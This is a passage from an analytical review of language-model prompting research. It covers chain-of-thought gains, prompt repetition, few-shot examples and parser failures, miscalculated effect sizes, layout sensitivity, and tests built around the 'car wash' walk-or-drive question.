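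*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that a model works out its answer step by step. It estimated, at each step of a response, the chance that the final answer would be correct. Turning on a model's thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before answering, raised the share of responses with a good chance at every step from 24% to 61%. Few of the extra successes came from responses that started badly and recovered. The paper concludes that thinking leaves more problems effectively solved before the response begins. That may go too far, because a good chance at the first step can depend on the steps the model is about to write.

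Reasoning also helps models recall stored facts, as *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found, but it can't supply facts they never learned. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 pairs of models with thinking mode off and on, using factual questions of increasing obscurity. Thinking helped in 18 pairs and added 2.3 points on average. The benefit was largest on moderately hard questions and disappeared on the most obscure. In some pairs accuracy fell by up to 11 points, largely because the thinking version declined to answer more often.

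### What happened to the gain

By 2025, asking for step-by-step reasoning was improving scores much less. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, a Wharton School report, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, asking each question 25 times under each prompt. One prompt told the model to answer directly without explanation or thinking, and another told it to "Think step by step."

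Five of the models had no built-in reasoning stage. Asking them for reasoning raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but GPT-4o-mini's gain of 4.4 points was not statistically significant. Replies took 35–600% longer, adding about 5 to 15 seconds. The request had little effect on the accuracy of the other three models, which reason by default. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini gained about 3 points each and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3, while replies took 20–80% longer, adding about 10 to 20 seconds.

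When Gemini 1.5 Pro reasoned, the share of questions it answered correctly on all 25 attempts fell by 17.2 percentage points, or 34 questions, a drop that a single run would not have shown. Writing more gives a model more chances to make a mistake, so it may answer a question correctly 24 times out of 25 instead of every time. That barely changes the average score but matters to anyone who needs consistent answers.

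Meincke and colleagues also ran the questions with no added instruction and found that many models reasoned anyway, so telling those models to "think step by step" requests something they already do. Pushkin and colleagues tested models on GSM8K with the problem alone and then with Kojima's sentence added. The sentence raised scores by 2.3 points for both Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, and Qwen2.5 7B. Llama 3.1 8B, which more often answered first and explained afterwards, gained 14.1 points.

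### The baseline changed too

Telling a model not to reason does not reliably stop it. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, asked 29 open models for the final answer without any working. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, 43% of the replies still ran past 16 tokens, and about two-thirds of these contained a real reasoning step. A model that already reasons under the baseline prompt has less to gain from being told to reason.

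To get a baseline without written reasoning, Ariel and colleagues began the answer for the model and cut it off after 16 more tokens. The difference was large for Qwen4-Max, a commercial flagship model that they ran with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500 it gained 2.7 points from step-by-step prompting when the baseline merely asked for a direct answer, and 16.0 when the baseline forced one. A simple formula accounts for most of the gap:

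gain over a requested answer ≈ (1 − share of long replies) × gain over a forced answer

Qwen4-Max gave long replies to 79% of the questions, so the formula predicts 0.21 × 16.0, or about 3.4 points. It assumes that long replies score like full reasoning and short ones like forced answers. This assumption worked fairly well in mathematics but failed on HotpotQA, a reading benchmark where long replies are often just long names.

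This makes it risky to compare the Wharton gains with those from 2022. Kojima's baseline started the answer for the model, much as the forced baseline does, while the Wharton baseline only asked for a direct answer. Some of the apparent decline in gains may come from models that reasoned anyway. The benchmarks also differ.

Written reasoning can still raise scores substantially. Among the 29 open models, the third with the largest gains on GSM8K improved by an average of 69 points over their scores when asked for a direct answer, more than twice the gain of text-davinci-002. But many newer models no longer need to be asked to reason. Ariel and colleagues note that the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off, so an evaluator who wants a direct answer from them has to ask for one or write the start of the reply.

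The choice of baseline can reverse the apparent effect of another prompt change. Showing the 29 models five example questions with answers but no working lowered their GSM8K accuracy by 5.7 points compared with a baseline that requested an answer, but raised it by 2.9 points compared with one that forced an answer. The examples nearly stopped the models from reasoning unprompted, cutting the share of long replies from 44% to 4%.

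### Tasks where reasoning lowers accuracy

Psychologists have found that people do worse on some tasks when they put their thoughts into words. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) adapted six of these tasks for language models, and reasoning caused large drops in performance on three of them.

In one of the three tasks, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to judge whether a new string followed them too. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4% when it reasoned first. Most other models lost between 2 and 9 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no loss. GPT-4o's 23-point loss is better evidence about reasoning than the paper's headline drop of 36.3 points, which is measured from GPT-4o answering directly to a different model, OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons.

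In another task, models had to pick out a person's face from five similar ones. All six models tested scored lower with reasoning, although one model's drop could have been due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that words are too coarse to capture what distinguishes one face from another.

The third task was to learn labels for ten vehicles by trial and error. One feature matched the label 80% of the time, while each vehicle's colour identified it uniquely. GPT-4o learned all ten labels in an average of 2.9 passes through the list when it answered directly, and 12.5 when it reasoned first. With reasoning, it tended to get stuck at about eight correct labels, the score it would get by always following the 80% rule.

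Reasoning had mixed effects on the other three tasks. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy at spotting logical contradictions from 53% to 94% on one set of sentences, and made no significant difference on a puzzle about tilting glasses of water. When models chose the best of four apartments from long descriptions, reasoning mostly helped, but Llama 3.1 70B often failed to give any answer after reasoning. Liu and colleagues picked all six tasks because thinking makes people do worse on them, so the results show that reasoning can lower a model's accuracy, but not how often it does.

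Newer work finds the same unevenness in models with built-in reasoning. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense questions, extended thinking helped models understand what a speaker meant socially but hurt on some trick questions about wording and physics, where the first answer was sometimes right. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that models failed more often when they reasoned longer about what other people believe or know. The length itself seems to cause some of these failures, since limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced them, though harder questions could also lead to both longer reasoning and more failures. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes a common pattern in which accuracy rises as reasoning gets longer and then falls.

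### Giving the model the question twice

Repeating the prompt is a cleaner test than asking for reasoning, because the model reads the same words twice and still answers directly. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested repetition on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek in February and March 2025.

A second copy of the prompt can help because these models process each token using only that token and the ones before it. If a prompt lists four possible causes of the seasons before asking the question, the model can't use the question when it processes the options. In the second copy, the options come after the question from the first copy, so the model can use the question when it processes them.

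Leviathan and colleagues tested each model on seven benchmarks. They ran three multiple-choice benchmarks twice, once with the question first and once with the options first, which made ten tests per model and 70 in all. Repetition won 47 tests and lost none, where a win or loss is a difference with a p-value below 0.1 on McNemar's test. That threshold is looser than the usual 0.05, but if repetition had no effect, chance would produce only three or four wins and about as many losses.

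In half of the 70 tests, the researchers used conditions where they expected repetition to help most, namely options-first prompts and two tasks they had designed to show the effect. In one of these tasks, the model reads a list of 50 names and must then give the 25th. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21.3% to 97.3%. Even if repetition won all 35 of the favourable tests, at least 12 of its wins came from the other 35, where the gains were smaller. In the course handout *Summary of Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, MacCormick reports that accuracy on OpenBookQA, a science test, typically rose from about 80% to 90% with the options first. With the question first, only three of the seven models improved significantly, for example from 92% to 95%.

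To test whether length alone explained the gain, the researchers padded the prompt with full stops to the same length as the repeated version, and accuracy did not improve. The second copy also repeats the instruction on how to format the answer, so some of the gain could come from the scorer accepting more replies. That would not explain why repetition helped more when the options came before the question, since both orders repeat the same instruction.

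The effect of repetition seems to depend on what is repeated. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated only the question, not the whole prompt, on three question-answering benchmarks and found no gain. One possible reason is that when the question appears twice after the passage, the model still processes the passage only once, before it reaches the question.

The effect mostly disappeared when models were told to think step by step. Repetition then raised scores in 5 of 28 tests, lowered them in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. Leviathan and colleagues point out that models often begin their reasoning by restating parts of the prompt, which gives them a second copy anyway. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) found that when newer reasoning models worked on long mathematical problems, between 20% and 44% of the three-token sequences in their reasoning came straight from the prompt,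 and the share rose as the problems got longer. The paper treats much of this copying as a fault to train away, so restating the prompt may help a model at first and then become wasteful.

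## Solved examples, answer formats and a Cohen's d of 10.98

Solved examples show a model what kind of question to expect and what a reply should look like. They can therefore raise a score by helping the model choose better answers or by making more of its replies readable to the scorer. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) reported a gain from examples with a Cohen's d of 10.98. Cohen's d measures effect size, and 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

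The study, from July 2026, tested five models on 200 articles from AG News, a dataset of news articles labeled World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. Every prompt contained the four category names, an instruction to reply with only the category name, and zero, one, two, three, five or eight solved examples. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations of model and number of examples once, at temperature 0, and limited replies to 20 tokens.

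They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four categories. A category's F1 combines precision (the share of articles the model put in the category that belong there) with recall (the share of the category's articles that the model found). Macro-F1 is usually close to plain accuracy when categories are similar in size and every reply is readable.

| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
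|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

Two examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 0.525 to 0.866, while Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3.3 70B did best with none. Each number of examples was tested with only one fixed set, so it is hard to separate the effect of the number from that of the particular examples. Prompts with one, two or three examples also left at least one category without any. Dwivedi and Soni suggest that eight examples overwhelmed Llama 3.1 8B's context capacity, but eight short news items take up a tiny fraction of the roughly 128,000 tokens it accepts. The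 choice or order of the examples could equally explain the poor result with eight.

### How many answers the scorer could read

A parser is a program that extracts an answer from a reply. Dwivedi and Soni's first parser failed on many replies from Llama 3.3 70B, which tended to explain its choice instead of just naming a category. They replaced it with one that looks for a category name anywhere in the reply.

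| Examples | Replies the first parser could not read | F1, first parser | F1, second parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.796 | 0.907 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0.542 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.304 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 0.256 | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.513 | 0.781 |

Five examples seemed to lower the score by 0.54 with the first parser, but the fall was 0.12 with the second. Answers that the first parser failed to read therefore made up about 77% of the apparent decline. With two examples, they made up about 37%.

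Dwivedi and Soni treat the rest of the decline as real classification errors, but some of it could come from misread replies. Their second parser takes the first category name it finds, so it would record "This covers the business side of football, so Sports" as Business. A failure rate of zero shows only that the parser found a category name in every reply. Dwivedi and Soni also propose that examples led the model to write longer replies with the label inside an explanation, and such replies are the most likely to be misread.

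The printed code can't have produced these figures. Like the second parser, the first one as printed searches the whole reply, so it would find "World", "Sports" or "Business" wherever the second does. The second could therefore recover only replies that wrote Science/Technology differently. With five examples, it recovered 74% of all replies, although only about a quarter of the articles belong in that category. The researchers probably ran a stricter first parser than the one they printed.

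The figures do fit together in another respect. If unread replies are spread evenly over the categories, they lower recall but not precision. When the scorer can read a share *a* of the replies, F1 should then shrink by a factor of

2a / (1 + a)

This rule predicts the first parser's scores for Llama 3.3 70B from the second parser's scores to within about 5 points at every number of examples.

Dwivedi and Soni believe that Llama 3.1 8B knew the categories but needed an example to learn the answer format. The study doesn't report how many of this model's replies were unreadable. By the same rule, about 57% of its replies without examples would have to have been unreadable to explain the whole rise from 0.525 to 0.866. That is possible, but the rise could also include better choices. The study gives no counts for Llama 4 Scout either, so the cause of its decline is just as uncertain. Unreadable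 replies can be ruled out as a cause only for Gemini Flash Lite and GPT-4o-mini, which had none, and their best gains of 3.6 and 5.2 points were not statistically significant.

### What Cohen's d divides by

Cohen's d expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

d = (new average − old average) / standard deviation

A Cohen's d of 0.2 is usually called small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls these values arbitrary and recommends comparing an effect with others in the same literature. A small effect can matter a great deal, as when a treatment with a d of 0.1 reliably lowers the suicide rate. Lakens also warns that researchers use the name "Cohen's d" for several calculations, which differ mainly in the standard deviation they divide by.

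Dwivedi and Soni's formula for d divides the gain by the standard deviation of individual items' contributions to the score. The gain was 0.341, so a d of 10.98 implies a standard deviation of only 0.031. Individual answers vary far more than that. If an answer counts as 1 when right and 0 when wrong, and a share p are right, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Treating F1 as the share of right answers gives a standard deviation of 0.50 without examples and 0.34 with two. The pooled value is 0.43, so d is about 0.80.

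The implied 0.031 is close to the standard error of the score. For 200 answers with a standard deviation of 0.43, the standard error is 0.43 / √200, or 0.030. The study's confidence intervals imply standard errors of 0.023 to 0.033 for this model. A d computed this way grows with the size of the test, so the same two scores on 2,000 articles would give a d of about 35.

Repeated runs of a test might also produce a standard deviation of 0.031, but this study had no repeated runs. At temperature 0, repeated runs should give nearly identical scores, so dividing by their standard deviation would make d extremely large.

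Dwivedi and Soni warn readers not to treat 10.98 as precise. They attribute its size partly to near-zero variance without examples, where they say the model failed very consistently. Their own results contradict this. Right-or-wrong answers vary most when about half are right, and the confidence interval without examples is wider than the one with two. Even if the variance without examples had been zero, the variation among the answers given with two examples would have kept d below 1.5.

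The study's other effect sizes have the same fault. The table gives recalculated values, and its last column shows Cohen's h, a related measure for percentages. Values of d and h appear without plus or minus signs.

| Comparison | Change in F1 (points) | Reported d | d from single answers | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 0 to 2 examples | +34.1 | 10.98 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 0 to 2 | −27.2 | 8.1 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
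| Llama 4 Scout, 0 to 1 | −18.2 | 5.3 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o-mini, 0 to 8 | +5.2 | 2.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Gemini Flash Lite, 0 to 2 | +3.6 | 1.70 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Gemini's reported gap of 1.70 standard deviations is inconsistent with its p-value of 0.23. A gap that large between two sets of 200 answers would be almost impossible to get by chance. A d of 0.12 would give a p-value of about 0.22.

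These recalculations treat F1 as accuracy, which is a weak assumption if many replies were unreadable. If 57% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to prompts without examples were unreadable, its accuracy would have been nearer 38% and d would be about 1.2, which is still a large effect.

### Cohen's h and the odds ratio

Cohen's h is designed for comparing two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₀

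For a rise from 0.525 to 0.866, this gives 2.39 − 1.62, or 0.77. The labels are the same as for d. The arcsine step stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, where answers vary less, so a gain from 90% to 95% counts for more than one from 50% to 55%. It also makes the standard error depend only on the number of answers. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), which uses d for continuous measurements and h for proportions, gives this error as √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀). With 200 answers per prompt, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.58 to 0.97, assuming the two sets of answers are independent.

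An odds ratio compares the odds of a right answer under each prompt. Odds are the number of right answers for each wrong one. Here they rise from 0.525 / 0.475, or 1.1, to 0.866 / 0.134, or 6.5, so the odds ratio is about 5.9. But the model is only 1.65 times as likely to be right, which is the ratio of its two scores. *A simple method for estimating relative risk using logistic regression* explains that odds ratios overstate this kind of ratio more as the outcome becomes more common, and right answers on a benchmark are usually common.

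A drawback of the plain ratio is that its size depends on whether right or wrong answers are counted. Right answers rise by a factor of 1.65, while wrong answers fall by a factor of about 3.6. The odds ratio is 5.9 for right answers and the inverse, 1/5.9, for wrong ones. Neither ratio shows the absolute size of a change. *What's the Risk* compares a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% with one from 45% to 90%, both of which are a doubling.

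To combine studies, researchers can convert an odds ratio to d by multiplying its natural logarithm by √3/π. Here that gives about 0.98 instead of 0.80. The conversion assumes that right and wrong answers come from splitting a continuous, roughly bell-shaped distribution in two, so it only approximates the d computed from the answers themselves.

### When both prompts use the same items

Lakens also describes a d for paired measurements, d_z, which divides the average change per item by the standard deviation of those changes. In the earlier invented example, a new prompt raised the score on 200 items from 60% to 67%, with 24 gains and 10 losses. The average change is 0.07 and the standard deviation of the changes is 0.41, so d_z is 0.17, while the ordinary d is 0.15.

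The difference can be much larger. With 14 gains and no losses, d_z would be 0.27, and with 60 gains and 46 losses it would be 0.10. In all three cases the scores are 60% and 67% and the ordinary d is 0.15, so d_z depends on both the size of a gain and its consistency across items. For Llama 3.1 8B, the two scores alone would be consistent with any d_z from about 0.49 to 0.72.

Pairing also changes the odds ratio, which is 2.4 when calculated as gains divided by losses (24/10) and 1.35 when calculated from the two totals. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) recommends another paired measure, the matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation, as the default for paired comparisons in software engineering. For right-or-wrong answers, it equals gains minus losses, divided by the number of changed items, which here is 14/34, or 0.41. It ignores the 166 items whose result stayed the same, so two gains and no losses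 would give the maximum value of 1.

The standard deviation used to compute d may be taken across models instead of test items. *EQUATOR* (2025) reported a d of 2.85 after a change of scoring method lowered the average score of nine models from 46.8 to 26.4. It divided the average drop by the standard deviation of the nine drops. The result shows that the drop was fairly consistent across models, but it isn't comparable to a d computed from answers to individual questions.

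### What can be compared across studies

The safest figures to compare across studies are the two scores in each study and the difference between them in percentage points. Cohen's h is a reasonable addition when both studies report shares of right answers, and so is a d computed from individual answers. Odds ratios can also be compared if both studies calculate them from total scores or both from paired changes. A d based on standard errors, repeated runs or differences between models should not be compared with any of these.

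Even a correct h depends on the items, because a prompt that helps with one kind of mistake will have a larger h on a benchmark full of items that tend to cause that mistake. Researchers should therefore report the number of items, the gains and losses, a confidence interval and which standard deviation they used. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) would add the smallest gain that the test could reliably have detected. If a prompt changes the form of the answer, the share of unreadable replies under each prompt is just as important, because no effect size can separate such replies from wrong answers.

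### Examples with random labels

Dwivedi and Soni support their view that examples mainly teach format by citing *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). That study gave six models 16 examples per prompt and tested two ways of getting an answer from each model. Replacing the examples' correct labels with random ones usually lowered scores by 0 to 5 points across 26 datasets, and most of the gain from having examples remained. Some drops were larger, such as the nearly 10 points that the model GPT-J lost on classification tasks when every label was wrong, although it still did better than with no examples.

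Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing their text with unrelated sentences generally lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text, but by at most 2 points when the researchers reversed the calculation and measured how well each label predicted the text.

In these experiments the scorer picked the permitted label to which the model assigned the highest probability. Every answer was readable, so parsing can't explain the gain. The experiments show that examples help a model settle on the right kind of text and labels, but not that they help a parser read its replies. They therefore support Dwivedi and Soni's account of Llama 3.1 8B less strongly than they first appear to.

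### Colons and spaces

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) took prompts that already contained examples and varied only their layout, such as capitalization, spacing, punctuation and the numbering of options. Across 53 tasks with ten layouts each, the median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 points, and the gap reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B.

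In one task, models sorted passages by type of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% when the scorer ranked the probabilities of the permitted answers, as in Min's experiments. In another set of results, the scorer checked whether the reply began with the right answer, and accuracy was 61.2% with the colons and 33.2% without them. The two comparisons may not involve the same model, but they are a reason to doubt that either layout is better in itself.

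Layout generally mattered more when answers were scored by checking the text of replies. The median gap rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Accuracy correlated with how often a model gave any permitted answer, at 0.64 to 0.76 for two LLaMA-2 models and above 0.93 for two Falcon models. Much of the gap under this scoring method may therefore come from invalid answers.

The gap between the best and worst layouts' scores is hard to compare across studies because it tends to grow as researchers try more layouts. Sclar and colleagues estimated that going from 10 to 20 layouts would widen the gap by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. For GPT-3.5, they searched 320 layouts and found a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56, so those figures can't be compared directly with the ones from ten layouts.

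### A reluctant reader

In December 2023, Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* described a test that hid one sentence, about the best thing to do in San Francisco, in a long collection of essays about startups. When asked about it, Claude 2.1, which could take in about 500 pages, often replied that the essays did not give a definite answer. Anthropic then started the model's reply with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:", which added no information about the answer, and the score rose from 27% to 98%.

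Those replies were readable, but in many of them the model declined to answer. Anthropic attributes this to training that discouraged unsupported claims, which made the model less likely to rely on a sentence that looked out of place. When asked about a sentence that belonged in one of the essays, the model answered correctly without the added words, wherever that essay appeared. It scored 90–95% with them. Anthropic calls this an improvement, which seems inconsistent with its report that the model was already right everywhere.

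The 71-point gain has a Cohen's h of about 1.8, more than twice the h for Llama 3.1 8B. Cohen's d calculated from single answers would be about 2.2, and the odds ratio is over 130, which converts to a d of 2.7. These measures agree closely for moderate changes but diverge when a score approaches 100%. Anthropic does not give the number of trials, so no confidence interval can be calculated for any of these figures.

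### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua and colleagues argue that rigid scoring creates much of the sensitivity to prompts that earlier researchers reported. They found that Gemma-2's scores on ARC-Challenge varied less once a second model judged its written replies. The average correlation between the four open models' rankings under different templates also rose, from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge but only from 0.15 to 0.50 on the harder GPQA Diamond.

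A rule-based parser can sometimes replace the second language model. On the MATH competition problems, Hua and colleagues used one that recognises equivalent expressions, so that 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same answer. Rankings were as steady with the parser as with the model judge, at about 0.96 for both. Individual answers were less steady, as on GPQA Diamond. When people checked 50 MATH questions, only 68% of the questions received the same verdict under all 12 templates.

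Sclar and colleagues preferred probability ranking because it avoids unreadable replies, but Hua and colleagues' results show that it can be very sensitive to layout. This may be because it measures which label is the most likely next word and never lets the model write an answer. The scoring method may therefore explain some of the 76-point gap and some of the benefit that Min and colleagues found from examples. But Hua and colleagues tested newer models that developers had trained to follow instructions, while most of the models Sclar and colleagues tested had no such training. To find out how much of the older models' sensitivity came from scoring, someone would have to rerun them on the same prompts and judge their full written replies.

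## The car wash question and the prompts that seem to fix it

A question that spread across social media in February 2026 asks whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash, but the short distance makes walking sound sensible. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

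The question is useful for studying prompts because language models almost certainly know that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed. A wrong answer is more likely to come from failing to use that knowledge than from lacking it, so a prompt that adds no facts might correct it.

Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* describes a larger test by Opper, a company that gives customers access to many developers' models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. Eleven of the 53 chose "drive" on a single try. Over ten further tries each, five models chose it every time and 33, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, never did. The share of right answers barely changed in the repeats, from 21% to 20%, but they showed that some of the single-try successes had been luck.

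Some right answers also came with bad reasons. Perplexity's Sonar first chose "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In the ten repeats, it made the same argument but concluded "walk" every time.

IBM describes two common online reactions to the question. Sceptics took the failures as proof that AI is not very intelligent, while others blamed the question for giving too little information. When Opper had 10,000 people answer it, 71.5% chose "drive". Some of the rest may have clicked carelessly, but the answer is evidently less obvious than it looks.

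### Naming the task before answering

Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, tested which parts of a longer prompt lead a model to the right answer. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports this study and a follow-up. In the first study, the distance in the question was changed to 100 metres, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered it 20 times under each of six conditions.

| Added to the question | "Drive" answers out of 20 | Share |
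|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0% |
| A role | 0 | 0% |
| A role and background facts about the user | 6 | 30% |
| A role and the STAR framework | 17 | 85% |
| A role, STAR and background facts | 19 | 95% |
| All of these and retrieved documents | 20 | 100% |

STAR stands for Situation, Task, Action, Result, a formula that job candidates often use to structure their answers. Jo adapted it by telling the model to describe the situation, state the goal, choose an action that would achieve it, and give the result.

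Jo attributes the gain to the model stating the goal before it reaches a conclusion. On the "Task" line, the model writes something like "get the car washed", and the next line asks for an action that achieves this. Walking does not get the car washed, so "drive" becomes a more likely continuation. Without the framework, the model tends to go straight from the short distance to "walk".

STAR is a content-neutral prompt because its wording doesn't mention cars and would be the same for any question. It raised the score far more than the background facts did. But Jo did not test the "Task" line separately or include a plain request to think step by step, so the gain might come from writing almost any reasoning before the answer.

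The first study's abstract reports a p-value of 0.001 and an odds ratio of 13.22 for the rise from 0% to 85%. Those figures actually belong to the comparison between STAR (85%) and the background facts (30%):

(17 / 3) / (6 / 14) = 13.22

Comparing STAR's 17 right answers out of 20 with 0 out of 20 would give an infinite odds ratio and a p-value of about 0.00000003 on Fisher's exact test. The abstract therefore understates the evidence that STAR changed the answer to this question. The evidence for the further additions is much weaker, since going from 17 right answers to 19 gives a p-value of about 0.6, and even going from 17 to 20 gives 0.23.

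These p-values apply only to this question, because the 20 answers are repeated samples on a single item. The question was also famous because models got it wrong, and a score of 0% can only stay the same or rise. *BrainBench* points out that a test with one question can't show the range of mistakes models make.

### The same framework inside a longer prompt

Jo's March 2026 follow-up tested STAR in a real product, the job interview coaching tool InterviewMate, this time with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The tool's prompt had grown to more than 60 lines, including STAR.

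With the original ten-line prompt, the model said "drive" in all 20 trials and in all 100 trials of a repeat test. Inside the InterviewMate prompt, it said "drive" in none of 20 trials with one candidate's profile and in 6 of 20 with another's. The difference between these two results was statistically significant (p = 0.02), even though both profiles described careers in technology and the differences between them had no obvious connection to cars.

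Jo did not ask Sonnet 4.6 the question without STAR. The 100% result therefore doesn't show how much STAR helped, since the newer model might have done well without it.

Jo thinks the fall happened because the InterviewMate prompt's instruction to "Lead with specifics" leads the model to give a conclusion before it has worked through the STAR steps. In one informal trial, the model began with "Short answer: Walk." It then went through the steps, stated that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. Llama 3.1 8B similarly committed to an answer early in the mixed-drinks problem described earlier.

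The counted trials give some support to the idea that a model can notice the constraint without answering correctly, or the reverse. With the second profile, seven replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of them counted as "drive" answers. The other four "drive" answers did not mention it.

But order is only one of several possible causes. The long prompt also gives the model the role of an interview candidate and sets a length of 30 to 60 words for most answers, which leaves little room for four steps of reasoning. Jo did not vary these features separately or test prompts of intermediate length.

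The follow-up also corrects the first study, which had presented its results as support for InterviewMate's design. Jo now says those results apply only to short prompts in which STAR is the main instruction.

### More questions with the same kind of answer

Testing more questions would show whether such a prompt works beyond the car wash question. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built a set of 1,145 requests that cannot succeed. In one, the user wants to move sand in an open funnel and asks how many trips it will take. In another, the user plans to pay a supermarket with amusement-park tokens and asks how much change they will get. To pass, a model has to point out the problem early and not go on to the calculation.

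The most effective of three added instructions told the model to check first whether the task met basic real-world conditions and, if not, to say so and stop. It raised GLM-5.1's pass rate from 25.9% to 57.4% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 13.4% to 42.5%. The other two instructions added 18 to 22 percentage points.

These are large gains across many questions, but every request in the set is impossible, so a model that replied "that can't work" to everything, with a suitable explanation, would score 100%. Wu and colleagues did not measure how often the instructions made models reject reasonable requests. The best instruction also told the model to stop, which the scorer required for a pass, so part of the gain may come from the instruction telling models what kind of reply to give.

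A second instruction made the model first state whether the task was feasible. The share of GLM-5.1's replies that never raised the problem fell from 27.1% to 0.2%, but only 43.8% of replies passed. In most of the failed replies, the model presumably noticed the problem and carried on anyway, or noticed it too late.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary common sense but do not apply it. They took replies in which four models had noticed the problem but complied anyway, and asked the same models about the underlying fact without the story. The models answered correctly in at least 90% of cases. This result is less surprising because their first replies had already shown that they knew about the problem. The researchers did not repeat the test on replies that had missed the problem altogether.

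The low starting scores also do not measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote requests to make them more misleading and kept those that fooled strong models.

### Changing one fact so that walking is right

Li and colleagues add the missing half of the test by asking each question in two versions. In the Active version, an unstated constraint applies, such as needing the car at the car wash. The Removed version changes one fact so that the constraint no longer applies. For example, someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card can walk.

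A minimal pair is a pair of questions that differ only in the fact being tested. If the two versions also differed in length, tone or topic, any of those could explain a change in the answer.

Li and colleagues measure selectivity, written S, which is how much more often a model acts on a constraint when it applies than when it doesn't:

S = p(Active) − p(Removed)

Each p is the share of answers that choose the action the constraint would require, here "drive". A model that answers "drive" when the errand is washing the car and "walk" when it is buying the gift card has an S of 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always answers "drive" has an S of 1 − 1 = 0. It gets every Active question right and every Removed question wrong, so its average accuracy over both versions is 50%, the same as for a model that always answers "walk".

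A prompt can move a model part of the way towards "always drive". Suppose a model says "drive" on 80% of Active questions and 20% of Removed ones, and an added instruction raises these to 95% and 35%. A test with only Active questions would show a gain of 15 points. But S stays at 0.60, so the model has become no better at distinguishing questions that require the car from those that don't.

This is a form of response bias, a general tendency to prefer one kind of answer. Jo's experiments don't directly rule it out, because neither study included a question whose right answer was "walk".

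### How distance competes with the need for the car

To find out what determines the answer, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven open models favoured the word "walk" over "drive" at each distance. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where only the distance should matter.

Each model's preference for walking to the car wash weakened with distance much as its preference for walking to get coffee did, but it started lower. Six of the seven models favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need for the car counted against walking, but a short distance could outweigh it. If a model had treated that need as decisive, it would have favoured driving at any distance.

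The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. But it also favoured driving to the coffee shop at 500 metres or more, and even at 10 metres it preferred walking only weakly, with odds of about 2.5 to 1. Its correct answer on the car wash therefore came partly from a general preference for driving.

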